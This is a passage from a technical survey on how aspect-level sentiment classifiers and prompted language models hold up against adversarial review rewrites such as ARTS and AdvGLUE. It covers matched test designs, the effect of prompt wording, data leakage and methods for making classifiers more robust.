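The aspect-level classifier lost between 9 and 35 points, while the review classifier never lost more than about two. Other review classifiers did a little worse. The largest loss among the four was six points, for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, when the rewrite added a summary about a person.

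This evidence that aspect-level classifiers are more fragile is weaker than it first seems, because the rewrites for whole reviews are far milder. A double negative turns "I love" into "I don't hate", and swapping a film's title changes no opinion. None of the five reverses the right answer, as RevTgt does, or adds opinions that conflict with it.

The film summaries and AddDiff both add text, but a summary adds background facts to a review of a couple of hundred words, while AddDiff adds up to three opposing opinions to a sentence of about twenty. To compare the two classifiers, a tester would have to add the same material to the same texts.

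Harel-Canada and colleagues provide some evidence that harder rewrites would also hurt classifiers that judge whole texts. They tested BERT on six datasets, three of them for sentiment, using changes that keep the label and changes that alter it in a known way. The label-altering changes exposed more errors on five of the six datasets. Some of the changes join two texts and divide the label between them, so the result isn't closely comparable to RevTgt. It still suggests that the large losses on RevTgt are partly due to the kind of rewrite rather than the kind of classifier.

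### A matched test

A fair comparison has to hold everything constant except whether the model receives the aspect. The following steps would do this:

1. Fine-tune both classifiers from the same version of BERT, with the same settings and the same number of examples. Repeat the training several times with different random starting points.
2. Test them on sentences whose aspects all have the same sentiment, with one target aspect per sentence. Have people confirm that the whole sentence has that sentiment too.
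3. Run the same attack on both, with the same limits on changed words, queries and similarity. Protect the target aspect's words in both cases, even though the sentence-level classifier doesn't need it.
4. Have people label every successful rewrite twice, once for the target and once for the whole sentence, without knowing which classifier it fooled. Accept it only if both labels are unchanged.
5. Take the sentences that both classifiers first got right, and compare the share on which an accepted rewrite fools each one.

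The second step makes the two tasks the same. In the SemEval test sets, about 535 laptop items and 892 restaurant items have no aspect whose sentiment differs from the target's, though several items can come from one sentence. The human check is necessary because the SemEval annotators marked only aspects that the text names. In a sentence like "The pasta was good, but I will never go back", the only marked aspect, the pasta, would be positive, but the sentence as a whole is not.

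If the aspect-level classifier learns only from sentences whose aspects all have the same sentiment, it can label them correctly without using the aspect, and the test would in effect compare two sentence-level classifiers. Its training data must therefore include sentences with mixed opinions. The sentence-level classifier can't learn from those, because they have no single correct label, so it should be trained on the same number of other sentences instead. Before the attack, the tester can run AddDiff on the aspect-level classifier. A score near BERT-Sent's 35% would mean that the classifier ignores the aspect.

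A useful control is a third classifier that receives the same word, such as "review", after every sentence in place of an aspect. If this classifier behaves like the sentence-level one, the input format makes no difference, and the tester can attribute the remaining gap to the aspect.

The attack in the third step chooses different rewrites for each classifier, so it helps to also test both on the same fixed set of rewrites. TextFlint can produce these with its general transformations, such as translating a sentence into another language and back, and it also includes 16 ready-made attacks. Testing each classifier on the rewrites that fooled the other is a further check, because rewrites that fool both probably exploit a weakness in BERT itself.

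### The test with invented numbers

Suppose both classifiers label the same 400 of 500 test sentences correctly. The attack causes the aspect-level classifier to mislabel 220 of these and the sentence-level classifier to mislabel 200. The attack's raw success rates are 55% and 50%, so the aspect-level classifier looks weaker.

The judges accept 132 of the 220 rewrites that fooled the aspect-level classifier and 140 of the 200 that fooled the sentence-level classifier. If the rejected rewrites count as failed attacks, the flip rates are 33% and 35%, so the sentence-level classifier now has the higher rate. Both rates are minimums, because the search stopped when it found a rewrite that the judges later rejected, and it might have found an acceptable one if it had continued.

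The next step is to see how far the errors overlap.

| | Sentence-level classifier fooled | Sentence-level classifier not fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect-level classifier fooled | 92 | 40 |
| Aspect-level classifier not fooled | 48 | 220 |

Only the 40 and the 48 tell the classifiers apart. With b and c for these two numbers and n for the number of sentences, the difference between the flip rates and its standard error are

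d = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here d is −2 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points. The usual margin of error is therefore 4.6 points either way, so the test shows no clear difference between the classifiers. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,100 sentences that both classifiers get right before the rewrite. The SemEval laptop and restaurant test sets have only 1,600 sentences between them, some with no aspect, so a matched test that can detect small differences needs new data.

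### What to expect from such a test

There are reasonable arguments for either result. The aspect might make the model harder to attack, because a classifier that has connected "burgers" with "tasty" can give less weight to the rest of the sentence, which leaves fewer words worth changing. BERT's resistance to AddDiff fits this idea. But AddDiff adds opposed opinions and a meaning-preserving attack does not, so giving less weight to the rest of the sentence may be of little use against synonyms.

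Anchoring the prediction to one aspect could also be a weakness. In "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", a sentence-level classifier can use two positive words. If an attack replaces "tasty" with a rarer synonym that the model doesn't process correctly, "crispy" may still keep the prediction positive. An aspect-level classifier that correctly focuses on the burgers loses its only evidence when "tasty" is replaced.

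An aspect-level classifier must also match the aspect it receives to the right words in the sentence, and this extra step can go wrong. Mamta and Ekbal lowered their classifier's accuracy by 25 points just by inserting words beside the aspect, which suggests that this match is easy to disturb. But they didn't try the same insertions on a sentence-level classifier, which the extra words might also have confused.

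These arguments imply different patterns of errors. If the sentence-level classifier benefits from several opinions that agree, its advantage should appear in sentences with two or more aspects and disappear in those with one. If the aspect-level classifier has trouble matching the aspect, it should do worse even in single-aspect sentences, especially after edits next to the aspect. If the aspect works as an anchor, edits far from the target should fool the aspect-level classifier less often than the sentence-level one. A tester who records the number of aspects and the position of each edit can check all three predictions without further attacks.

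BERT-Sent's results on the laptop reversals suggest that the difference in single-aspect sentences will be small.

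## Testing prompted large language models on the same rewrites

Most of the classifiers described so far learned the task from a few thousand labelled reviews. A large language model can attempt it without that training. The tester writes an instruction, adds the review and the aspect, and reads the sentiment from the model's reply. The whole text the model receives is called the prompt, and it often includes a few example sentences with their correct labels.

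A prompted model that hasn't been fine-tuned on SemEval reviews has had less opportunity to learn to ignore the aspect, a known cause of error. But its answers also depend on the wording of the question, the examples in the prompt and the required output format.

A prompted classifier computes M(S, a; p), where S is the review, a is the aspect and p is the rest of the prompt. A test that rewrites the review, as ARTS does, compares M(S, a; p) with M(S′, a; p), and the correct answer may change. A test that rewrites the instruction compares M(S, a; p) with M(S, a; p′), and the correct answer stays the same if the new instruction specifies the same task. A tester who changes both at once can't tell which change caused a wrong answer.

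### gpt-3.5-turbo on the whole of ARTS

Wu and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 on all of ARTS as a baseline for their own method. Their prompt contains three labelled sentences, one for each sentiment, with questions such as "What is the sentiment polarity of the aspect screen in this sentence?" They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to 0. The table compares its results with those of the BERT and RoBERTa-base models they fine-tuned.

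| Model | Laptops: accuracy | Laptops: F1 | Laptops: ARS | Restaurants: accuracy | Restaurants: F1 | Restaurants: ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, three examples | 68.89% | 56.22% | 46.39% | 79.21% | 61.33% | 45.01% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 70.43% | 66.55% | 49.53% | 78.56% | 69.35% | 57.86% |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 74.96% | 72.16% | 56.27% | 79.26% | 70.47% | 59.96% |

On restaurants, gpt-3.5-turbo and RoBERTa got almost the same number of sentences wrong (734 and 732), but gpt-3.5-turbo's ARS is 15 points lower because its errors are spread across more groups (a group is an original and its rewrites). RoBERTa's errors affect 448 of the 1,120 groups, while those of gpt-3.5-turbo affect 616, or little more than one error per failed group. It often classified most versions of a sentence correctly and failed on one. On laptops, both models made about 1.7 errors per failed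 group, so the pattern may be specific to the restaurant prompt or data.

Wu and colleagues don't list the accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo for each rule, so the cause of these errors is unknown. On restaurants, the model's F1 is 18 points below its accuracy, twice the gap for RoBERTa. F1 in this field usually gives each label equal weight, so the model may be particularly weak on one label, probably neutral, which is the rarest. Malformed replies could also cause the gap, because some scoring software treats an unexpected answer as an extra label with an F1 of zero.

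### The same models with different prompts

In *RoCoIns*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much the prompt matters. They drew 300 restaurant items at random for each ARTS rule and ran gpt-3.5-turbo and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, at temperature 0. For prompts with examples, they repeated the test three times with different examples and averaged the results.

In their plain prompt, Zhang and colleagues asked for the sentiment in ordinary English. Their code-style prompt presents the task as a Python class, with a descriptive name, a comment explaining the inputs, and functions such as "is_positive". The model reads the code as text, without running it, and fills in the answer. The researchers expected this format to be less ambiguous than English. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and a code-style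 prompt whose examples include rewritten sentences.

The table shows attack success rates.

| Prompt | davinci-003: RevTgt | davinci-003: RevNon | davinci-003: AddDiff | gpt-3.5-turbo: RevTgt | gpt-3.5-turbo: RevNon | gpt-3.5-turbo: AddDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no examples | 44.11% | 20.00% | 13.19% | 49.42% | 36.09% | 42.67% |
| Plain, six examples | 25.09% | 11.39% | 10.16% | 29.19% | 17.03% | 16.40% |
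| Chain of thought, six examples | 24.04% | 9.35% | 7.65% | 34.67% | 14.02% | 14.28% |
| Code, six examples | 23.52% | 5.79% | 5.08% | 23.35% | 14.40% | 10.08% |
| Code, examples include rewrites | 21.97% | 6.52% | 4.66% | 22.43% | 13.40% | 12.71% |

Adding examples has the largest effect. For gpt-3.5-turbo on AddDiff, six examples lower the rate from 42.67% to 16.40%. Some of this gain may come from better formatting, because the examples also show the model how to reply. A tester who reported only the higher rate would make the model look more than twice as fragile as one who reported only the lower one.

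The evidence for the code format is weaker. With six examples in each prompt, the format raised gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on the rewrites from 67.3% to 71.33% for RevTgt, from 77.3% to 79.6% for RevNon and from 72% to 72.33% for AddDiff. With 300 items per rule, each of these scores has a margin of error of about five points. Zhang and colleagues also tried three code designs on film-review sentences from AdvGLUE. The attack success rates were 17.83%, 18.6% and 20.93%, compared with 19.23% for the plain prompt, so one code design did worse than plain English. The test used only 148 sentences, so each sentence changes the rate by about 0.7 points.

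The AddDiff results also show why a tester should report accuracy alongside the attack success rate. The code format lowered the success rate by six points but barely changed accuracy on the rewrites. The success rate leaves out items the model originally got wrong, and accuracy on the originals fell from 83.33% to 81.67% with the code format.

Including rewritten sentences among the prompt's examples made little difference to accuracy on ARTS. Averaged over the three rules, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 74.4% both with and without them, while text-davinci-003 scored 79.4% with them and 78.7% without. Such a prompt also shows the model the kinds of rewrites it will be tested on, so its score should be kept separate from those of prompts with ordinary examples.

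### Comparison with the fine-tuned models

The next table compares the prompted models' accuracy on restaurant rewrites with the 2020 results for BERT and the results for Wu and colleagues' RoBERTa-base model. The prompted models used the plain prompt with six examples.

| Model | RevTgt | RevNon | AddDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, prompted | 67.0% | 86.0% | 76.0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, prompted | 67.3% | 77.3% | 72.0% |
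| BERT, fine-tuned | 63.00% | 83.33% | 79.20% |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 64.06% | 82.66% | 83.48% |

On RevTgt, the prompted models are only about three or four points ahead of the fine-tuned models, which is within the margin of error. Their lead would probably be much larger if shortcuts in the SemEval training data were the main reason for missed reversals. Both prompted models have trouble with the same rule as the fine-tuned models, so reversals must be difficult for other reasons too. Some of the rewrites are ungrammatical, and others have a debatable new label.

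On AdvGLUE's film sentences, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 79.05% with the plain prompt and 83.1% with the code prompt. The best model in the 2021 comparison scored 66.83%. But the test had only 148 sentences, and AdvGLUE's items were selected using BERT and RoBERTa but not gpt-3.5-turbo, which gives gpt-3.5-turbo an advantage.

The results of the two gpt-3.5-turbo studies also differ. Weighting the plain-prompt scores from *RoCoIns* to match the proportions of the full restaurant set gives an accuracy of about 75%, four points lower than Wu and colleagues report. The studies used different prompts, examples and samples, and possibly different model versions, so gpt-3.5-turbo has no single score on ARTS.

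### Edits to the instruction

In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) divided prompts into five parts: the role assigned to the model, the main instruction, background information, the required output format and examples. They edited one part at a time by inserting stray characters, swapping in synonyms, deleting words, rephrasing sentences or removing the whole part. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and three open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters.

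In tests by Zheng and colleagues, edits to the main instruction caused the most failures. The failure rate averaged about 60% when the edits changed the instruction's wording and 84.7% when they removed it. However, the researchers counted every wrong output as a successful attack, even if the model would also have failed with the original prompt. Their control edits, which left the meaningful parts of the prompt alone, had failure rates of 54% to 61%. Compared with the control edits, changing the instruction's wording added five to seven percentage points and removing it added 23. Edits to the role or the examples caused no more failures than the control edits.

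They also report higher rates after applying a filter meant to keep the prompts plausible. The filter ranks the edited prompts by how much they raise perplexity and keeps the top 20%, which are the most unusual according to a language model. The unfiltered rates are probably a better guide to the effect of ordinary rewording.

The four tasks are medical question answering, translation, rating password strength and writing code, none of which is sentiment analysis. The same study uses PromptRobust, a 2023 benchmark of edited prompts, as a baseline, but only on these tasks. The study gives testers good reason to vary the main instruction first, but it does not estimate how much an aspect-level score would change.

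Fine-tuning appears to reduce this dependence. In *Leveraging fine-tuning of large language models for aspect-based sentiment analysis*, Fehle, Kruschwitz and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three styles of prompt and found that a concise prompt was often enough.

### Ordinary accuracy of newer models

More recent models do well on the unmodified reviews. In *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs*, Liskowski and Jankowski (2026) compared general models with models they had fine-tuned for the data company Snowflake. The table shows accuracy on SemEval 2014. The last two models were trained only on the SemEval training reviews.

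| Model | Laptops | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.36% | 87.19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.36% | 87.90% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 82.41% | 89.87% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 73.22% | 81.09% |
| ModernBERT, 395 million parameters, fine-tuned | 83.83% | 88.35% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 87.16% | 91.76% |

Fine-tuning the small Llama model raised its accuracy by 14 points on laptops and 11 on restaurants, enough to outperform models many times its size. But it also trained the model on the same one-sided sentences that BERT learned from. Liskowski and Jankowski did not test the models on rewritten text, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuned model is more or less robust than the prompted one.

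Their abstract claims an advantage of up to 10 points over GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured on their own collection of 17 public datasets and synthetic reviews, which adds the labels "mixed" and "unknown". Some of the advantage may come from knowing how each dataset uses its labels. On one collection of user reviews, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 91.29% and GPT-4o scored 77.35%, a gap that is hard to explain by reading ability alone.

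Prompted models do much worse when they also have to find the aspects. Šmíd, Přibáň and Král (2024), in *LLaMA-Based Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, asked Orca 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, to list every aspect in a restaurant review with its category and sentiment. On SemEval 2016 reviews, its F1 was 39.08% with ten examples in the prompt and 78.82% after fine-tuning. An answer counts only if all three elements match exactly, so these scores can't be compared with the accuracy of a model that is given the aspect.

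By late 2026, gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003 are several generations old. The general models that Liskowski and Jankowski tested date from 2024, and the newer models that Zheng and colleagues studied did not classify sentiment. None of these studies tested current frontier models on ARTS, AdvGLUE or paraphrased reviews, and the older models' scores can't be assumed to apply to them. Current models might make far fewer errors, or they might still miss the reversals that RoBERTa-large missed despite its higher ordinary accuracy.

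### When "neutral" looks like a failure

Groups of annotators use the label "neutral" differently, and a prompted model has to guess which convention applies, whereas a fine-tuned model learns one from its training labels. Wu and colleagues' restaurant prompt includes an example that labels a bar neutral when the reviewer merely mentions it. Šmíd and colleagues instead define neutral as "mildly positive or mildly negative", and their prompt gives that label to the price of sushi that isn't the cheapest. Liskowski and Jankowski found that annotators often confuse neutral with positive or negative when the opinion is weak, especially in short texts.

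How "neutral" answers are scored matters most for reversals. Suppose a tester changes "the food is great" to "the food is not great" and expects "negative". A model that answers "neutral" has responded to the change, and some readers would agree with it. Plain accuracy marks that answer as wrong, the same as "positive", which would show no response to the change. In *RoCoIns*, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo on RevTgt from 67.3% to 62%, and Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures partly to reasoning that drifted towards neutral.

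If the prompt offers a "mixed" option, a model may choose it because the sentence as a whole is mixed, as when AddDiff appends complaints about other aspects to a sentence that praises the food. That answer is wrong if the question is about the food, although "mixed" may be the best answer when the original opinion on the food was itself divided. The usual SemEval test sets leave out items with divided opinions, so a prompt for ARTS should offer only positive, negative and neutral.

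The tester should therefore count changes between positive and negative separately from changes to or from neutral. Suppose a model gets 400 originals right but 100 of their reversals wrong, repeating the old label on 30 and answering "neutral" on 70. The raw flip rate is 25%. Human judges then label all 400 reversals without seeing the model's answers. They don't support the expected label for 40 of the "neutral" cases, or for 10 of the 300 that the model got right. Dropping these 50 cases leaves 60 errors in 350, or 17%. Judging only the model's errors would have biased the result in its favour by keeping the 10 doubtful successes in the score.

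Some labels are wrong. Šmíd and colleagues found a restaurant dataset that labels the service in "worst service i ever had" as positive, so their model's answer of "negative" was counted as an error.

### Reviews the model may have seen before

The SemEval reviews have been public since 2014 and ARTS since 2020, so either could be in a large language model's training data. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls such data leakage a general problem for robustness tests, because the models are trained on so much text.

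Leakage can raise or lower a robustness score. A model that has memorised the ARTS labels will seem more robust than it is. If it has memorised only the SemEval originals, it may seem less robust than it is, because it can match a reversed sentence to its original and return the old label.

The best protection is to rewrite new reviews, preferably ones posted after the model's training data ends. The three ARTS rules still work, as long as people mark the opinion words and check the results. If a language model helps with the rewriting, it should not be the model under test. The new set should stay off public websites until testing is finished.

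Comparing the model's scores on the old and new sets gives a rough estimate of the leakage. A lower score on the new set may only mean that its sentences are harder, so the tester also needs a model that can't have seen the ARTS answers. BERT is suitable, since Google pretrained it in 2018 and the usual fine-tuning uses only the SemEval training reviews. Suppose the large language model scores 90% on ARTS and 82% on the new set, while BERT scores 77% and 75%. The large model's drop is six points greater than BERT's, and leakage is a plausible reason. However, BERT may do worse on reviews written in a different style from its training data, which would hide part of the effect.

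### A procedure for prompted models

1. Choose the prompt on separate sentences. Before running the test, fix the wording, the examples, the settings and the rules for reading the reply.
2. Write about five versions of the instruction that ask the same question. Report the score for each version, along with the average and the range.
3. If the prompt includes examples, use equal numbers for each label. On film reviews, Zhang, Wang and colleagues got better results with balanced examples than with unbalanced ones.
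4. Ask about one sentence and one aspect per request, and start a new conversation each time. A model that can still see the original may compare it with the rewrite.
5. Run every item several times, including the originals.
6. Count refusals and malformed replies separately from wrong labels.
7. Record the exact model version and the date, because a provider can change the model behind a name.
8. Run a fine-tuned classifier on the same items, so that the score has a reference point.

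Fixing the prompt in advance matters because a tester who tries twenty prompts on the test set and reports the best one has partly fitted the prompt to the test. Reporting the worst one to show that a model is fragile has the same problem.

Repeated runs are necessary because a temperature of 0 reduces random variation but may not remove it. If a second run on the unchanged originals turns 4% of the correct answers into wrong ones, a flip rate of 6% on AddDiff would be mostly noise.

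An attack magnifies this problem, because it stops at the first wrong answer. If a model gave a random wrong answer to 1% of queries, the chance of at least one in 166 independent queries (TextFooler's average for a short film-review sentence) would be

1 − 0.99¹⁶⁶ ≈ 81%

An attack could seem to succeed on most sentences without finding a harmful edit, so the tester should resubmit each successful rewrite several times and accept it only if most of the answers are wrong. Many attacks also need the probability of the correct label, which a commercial service may not provide. A fixed set of rewrites avoids both problems.

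Malformed replies can change the score as much as the choice of model. If a model gives 410 correct labels, 50 wrong ones and 40 replies with no usable label, its accuracy is 82% if the unusable replies count as errors and 89% if they are excluded. The tester should report both figures and list the unusable replies separately for originals and rewrites. If most of them occur on the rewrites, the rewrites are disrupting the reply format. This is a weakness in a working system, but a different one from misreading the opinion.

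## Making a classifier more robust and checking that it worked

Fine-tuned classifiers fail on ARTS largely because their training sentences rarely require them to use the aspect. Developers can change those sentences, mark the aspect more clearly in the input, pretrain the model differently or redesign the network. The easiest repairs change only the data.

### Training on mixed opinions

Xing and colleagues trained their nine models on the mixed-sentiment sentences of MAMS instead of the SemEval restaurant reviews and tested them on the restaurant items of ARTS. In a second experiment, they trained on the SemEval reviews plus rewrites of those reviews made with the three ARTS rules. The table shows the Aspect Robustness Score (ARS) of six models for each set of training data.

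| Model | Restaurants: SemEval | Restaurants: MAMS | Restaurants: SemEval and rewrites | Laptops: SemEval | Laptops: SemEval and rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemNet | 21.52% | 24.02% | 37.95% | 16.93% | 31.82% |
| TD-LSTM | 30.18% | 41.60% | 62.76% | 22.57% | 54.86% |
| GCN | 24.73% | 46.51% | 61.52% | 19.91% | 56.43% |
| CapsBERT | 55.36% | 61.43% | 75.80% | 25.86% | 61.23% |
| BERT | 54.82% | 62.77% | 74.82% | 50.94% | 65.67% |
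| BERT-PT | 59.29% | 62.77% | 74.64% | 53.29% | 66.93% |

MAMS helped every model. BERT gained about 8 points, GCN almost 22 and MemNet only 2.5. BERT-PT gained 3.5 points and ended with the same score as BERT, so its extra pretraining on reviews no longer gave it an advantage on this test.

Models trained on MAMS still make many errors. When Xing and colleagues applied their rules to the MAMS test set, BERT got 84.51% of the original items right but had an ARS of 61.38%. This 23-point gap is only five points smaller than the one on SemEval restaurants, although part of both gaps arises because ARS counts an item as right only if the model gets every version of it right.

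### Training on rewrites made by rule

Rule-made rewrites raised the ARS much more than MAMS did, and developers can make them for any domain with marked opinion words. Across all nine models and both datasets, the gains range from 13.64 points (BERT-PT on laptops) to 36.79 points (GCN on restaurants). The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 32.85, and its introduction gives a range of 11.87 to 35.37. Neither matches the results table, so anyone citing the gain should calculate it from the table.

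Xing and colleagues don't report how the models trained on rewrites did on the original items alone. The ARS gives a lower limit, because an item counts only if the model gets the original right. BERT's ordinary accuracy on restaurants was therefore at least 74.82% after this training, compared with 83.04% before. It may have lost nothing or as much as eight points on restaurants, and as much as twelve on laptops. If it lost nothing on restaurants, its flip rate there fell from 34% to about 10%.

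The larger problem is that the same rules produced both the training and test rewrites, so a model can learn the patterns those rules leave. BERT-Sent evidently did, because it gained 34.91 points on restaurants without receiving the aspect, while BERT gained 20. BERT-Sent also had more room to improve, however. Xing and colleagues also collected AddDiff's phrases from the entire dataset, so a phrase such as "service is severely slow" can appear in both training and test rewrites.

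Part of the benefit is probably real, since recognising that "terrible" is the opposite of "tasty" is part of the task. Agha and colleagues also used adversarial training to raise the ARS of an existing model, HAABSA++. A high ARS after such training isn't enough to show whether the model has become better at interpreting text or more familiar with the rewriting rules.

### Training on the output of an attack

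An attack can supply training examples without needing opinion words to be marked in the data. Mamta and Ekbal ran their Shapley attack on the training reviews, added the rewritten reviews to the original training data and fine-tuned the classifier again. They then ran a new attack on the retrained classifier. The table shows accuracy before and after the new attack and the share of words it changed.

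| Share of attack outputs added | English: before | English: after | English: words changed | Hindi: before | Hindi: after | Hindi: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.82% | 11.02% | 13% | 74.71% | 20.40% | 15% |
| 10% | 76.81% | 20.63% | 14% | 75.05% | 32.65% | 16.2% |
| 50% | 76.76% | 21.11% | 15% | 74.63% | 34.35% | 18.5% |
| 100% | 75.71% | 37.14% | 16% | 74.94% | 39.22% | 20% |

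With all the outputs added, the English classifier got about 237 of the 638 laptop items right under attack, up from 70. It got only seven fewer items right on the ordinary test, far too few to show that the repair did any harm. The attack's success rate, calculated from the two accuracies, fell from about 86% to 51%, so the attack still succeeds on about half of the items the repaired classifier otherwise gets right.

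In English, going from 10% to 50% of the outputs added half a point, and going from 50% to 100% added sixteen points. In Hindi, most of the gain came from the first 10%. Mamta and Ekbal don't report repeated training runs for this experiment, so the jump in English may be partly random and doesn't establish that the full set is necessary.

Wrong labels are a more serious concern. When linguists judged a sample of this attack's English outputs, they gave only 80% of them the original label. If the outputs for the training reviews are similar, about one in five will train the classifier to keep its answer when the opinion has changed or become unclear. For example, a sentence in which "easy" has become "hard" would still be labeled "positive".

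The new attack won't reveal this damage, because it also scores the classifier against the original label. A classifier that has learned to keep predicting "positive" when the text contains "hard" would look more robust than one that classifies the text correctly. Developers can reduce the problem by having people check the outputs before training, or by removing those that another classifier labels differently.

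### Small changes to the word vectors

Karimi and colleagues avoid writing new sentences by shifting the word vectors during training, in the direction that most lowers the probability of the correct label. They call the method BERT Adversarial Training. The model processes both the ordinary input x and the shifted input x + r, and the training loss is the sum for both:

L = −log p(y | x; θ) − log p(y | x + r; θ)

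Here y is the correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and r is the shift, whose size is ε. The first term rewards a correct answer on the real sentence, and the second rewards the same answer after the shift. The program does not shift the classification token's vector, because also shifting that vector did not improve the results.

Karimi and colleagues tested the method only on ordinary SemEval reviews, so their results are not evidence that it makes a classifier robust to rewrites. Accuracy rose from 78.89% to 79.35% on laptops, or about three more correct items, and from 85.92% to 86.03% on restaurants, or about one more. The baselines were BERT-PT models with carefully chosen settings, and that choice alone had raised accuracy above BERT-PT's published scores by 0.8 points on laptops and 1.0 on restaurants.

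The method can also lower performance if the shift is too large. With ε = 5, the largest value Karimi and colleagues tried, BERT without the extra pretraining lost 1.3 points on laptops. They suggest that such a large shift produces inputs that no longer resemble the original, although the label stays the same. The method may help with synonyms and typing errors. But it always trains the model to give the same answer after the change, so it can't teach the model to recognise a reversed opinion. Failure to recognise these reversals is the main weakness on ARTS.

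### Marking the aspect in the input

Developers can also show the model more clearly which aspect the question is about. Ma and colleagues compared three ways to do this:

- An aspect companion is the usual pair format, with the aspect as a second text.
- An aspect prompt adds a phrase to the sentence, such as "the target aspect is food".
- An aspect marker puts one special token before the aspect and another after it, as in "The [start] food [end] is tasty".

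The models were trained on ordinary SemEval reviews and tested on ARTS, so they could not have learned the rewriting rules. The scores below are plain accuracy over all ARTS items, averaged over five runs. Models in the first row receive only the sentence and classify it from the classification token. Models in the second row classify from the average of the network's outputs at the first and last tokens of the aspect. The last three rows add an input change to that design.

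| Input and output | BERT, laptops | BERT, restaurants | RoBERTa, laptops | RoBERTa, restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 54.91% | 53.86% | 56.24% | 60.45% |
| Output at the aspect | 70.59% | 77.36% | 74.67% | 79.75% |
| With companion | 69.40% | 76.78% | 75.13% | 80.63% |
| With prompt | 68.92% | 76.48% | 74.53% | 80.72% |
| With markers | 70.78% | 78.10% | 75.90% | 80.88% |

Reading the output at the aspect adds between 16 and 24 points. On top of that, markers add only 0.19 to 1.23 points, and the companion and the prompt both make BERT slightly worse. A model evidently needs information about where the aspect is, but providing it a second time has little effect. Markers are still a reasonable choice because they add almost no overhead and also raised ordinary accuracy in three of the four cases.

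### Pretraining on labelled opinions

Li and colleagues added a stage called supervised contrastive pretraining (SCAPT) between general pretraining and fine-tuning. They took five-star and one-star reviews from Yelp and Amazon, split them into sentences and kept those that mention an aspect from the SemEval training data. They labelled each sentence positive if its review had five stars and negative if it had one. This gave 1.56 million sentences about restaurants and 0.51 million about laptops.

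The main training task moves sentences with the same sentiment closer together in the model's vector space. The model turns each sentence i in a batch B into a sentiment vector sᵢ. The similarity of sentences i and c, relative to the rest of the batch, is

P(i, c) = exp(sᵢ · s_c / τ) / Σ_b exp(sᵢ · s_b / τ)

where the sum covers every sentence b except i, and τ, set at 0.07, controls how strongly the closest sentences dominate. The loss for sentence i is the negative logarithm of the average P(i, c) over all the other sentences with its label. It is low when sentences with the same label are close to each other and far from the rest. Two further tasks, reconstructing the review and predicting hidden aspect words, preserve information that the sentiment label doesn't contain.

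The method helps most with opinions that have no opinion word, such as a remark that the waiter poured water on a customer's hand. With the same BERT design, adding this pretraining raised accuracy on such items from 63.67% to 72.28% for restaurants and from 68.39% to 77.59% for laptops. Accuracy on items with an opinion word rose by only about two points. The larger gain on indirect opinions is valuable because the ARTS reversals mostly leave them out.

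It is harder to tell how much SCAPT improves robustness on ARTS, because Li and colleagues don't say whether their robustness scores are ARS or plain accuracy. They report that SCAPT's score falls from 89.11% on the original restaurant items to 80.06% on the robustness test, and from 82.76% to 76.13% on laptops. They print these scores beside the ARS of earlier models. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters.

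| Test | SCAPT, as reported | BERT-PT, ARS | BERT-PT, plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 80.06% | 59.29% | 80.7% |
| Laptops | 76.13% | 53.29% | 73.4% |

If the SCAPT scores are ARS, the method beats BERT-PT by more than 20 points on both datasets. If they are plain accuracy, it is slightly worse on restaurants and less than three points better on laptops. Plain accuracy seems more likely, because an ARS of 80.06% would beat every model that Xing and colleagues trained on rewrites made with the ARTS rules, even though SCAPT never saw such rewrites.

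### Grammar and synthetic sentences

Fei and colleagues combine changes to the network, the data and the training method. Their network receives a grammatical analysis that links related words and labels each link. In "The food is fabulous, and anyway we enjoy the journey", the link from "fabulous" to "food" marks "food" as the subject. The network learns to weight the links and their labels according to the aspect being classified. A link can connect an aspect with its opinion even when many other words separate them.

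A program then makes three kinds of synthetic training sentences. The first kind changes the opinion on the target. The program finds opinion words without human annotations, using four grammatical relations such as an adjective modifying the aspect, and replaces them with the help of a sentiment dictionary. The second kind changes background wording, for example by translating a sentence into another language and back. The third adds opinions on other aspects. Automatic filters remove doubtful results, but people don't check the training sentences.

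Two more training methods use these sentences. One trains the model to predict sentiment from features that don't reveal which kind of change produced a sentence. The other, like SCAPT, moves examples with the same sentiment closer together and examples with different sentiments further apart.

The table shows results for models trained on the SemEval restaurant reviews, with or without the additions. The ARTS scores are "as reported" because it is unclear how Fei and colleagues calculated them. Their separate scores for each rule imply that BERT's plain accuracy was about 77% before the synthetic data and 85% after it, a gain of about eight points, which is similar to the reported gain.

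| Model and training | SemEval accuracy | ARTS, as reported | MAMS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.04% | 66.23% | 51.32% |
| BERT and synthetic sentences | 84.66% | 75.35% | 56.85% |
| BERT and grammar | 87.05% | 75.01% | 57.03% |
| BERT, grammar and synthetic sentences | 87.15% | 80.65% | 62.37% |
| All of these and both training methods | 87.87% | 82.38% | 63.58% |

Adding grammatical information or synthetic sentences makes the classifier more robust, and adding both helps more. The two training methods add less than two points to any score. None of the additions lowers accuracy on the original text.

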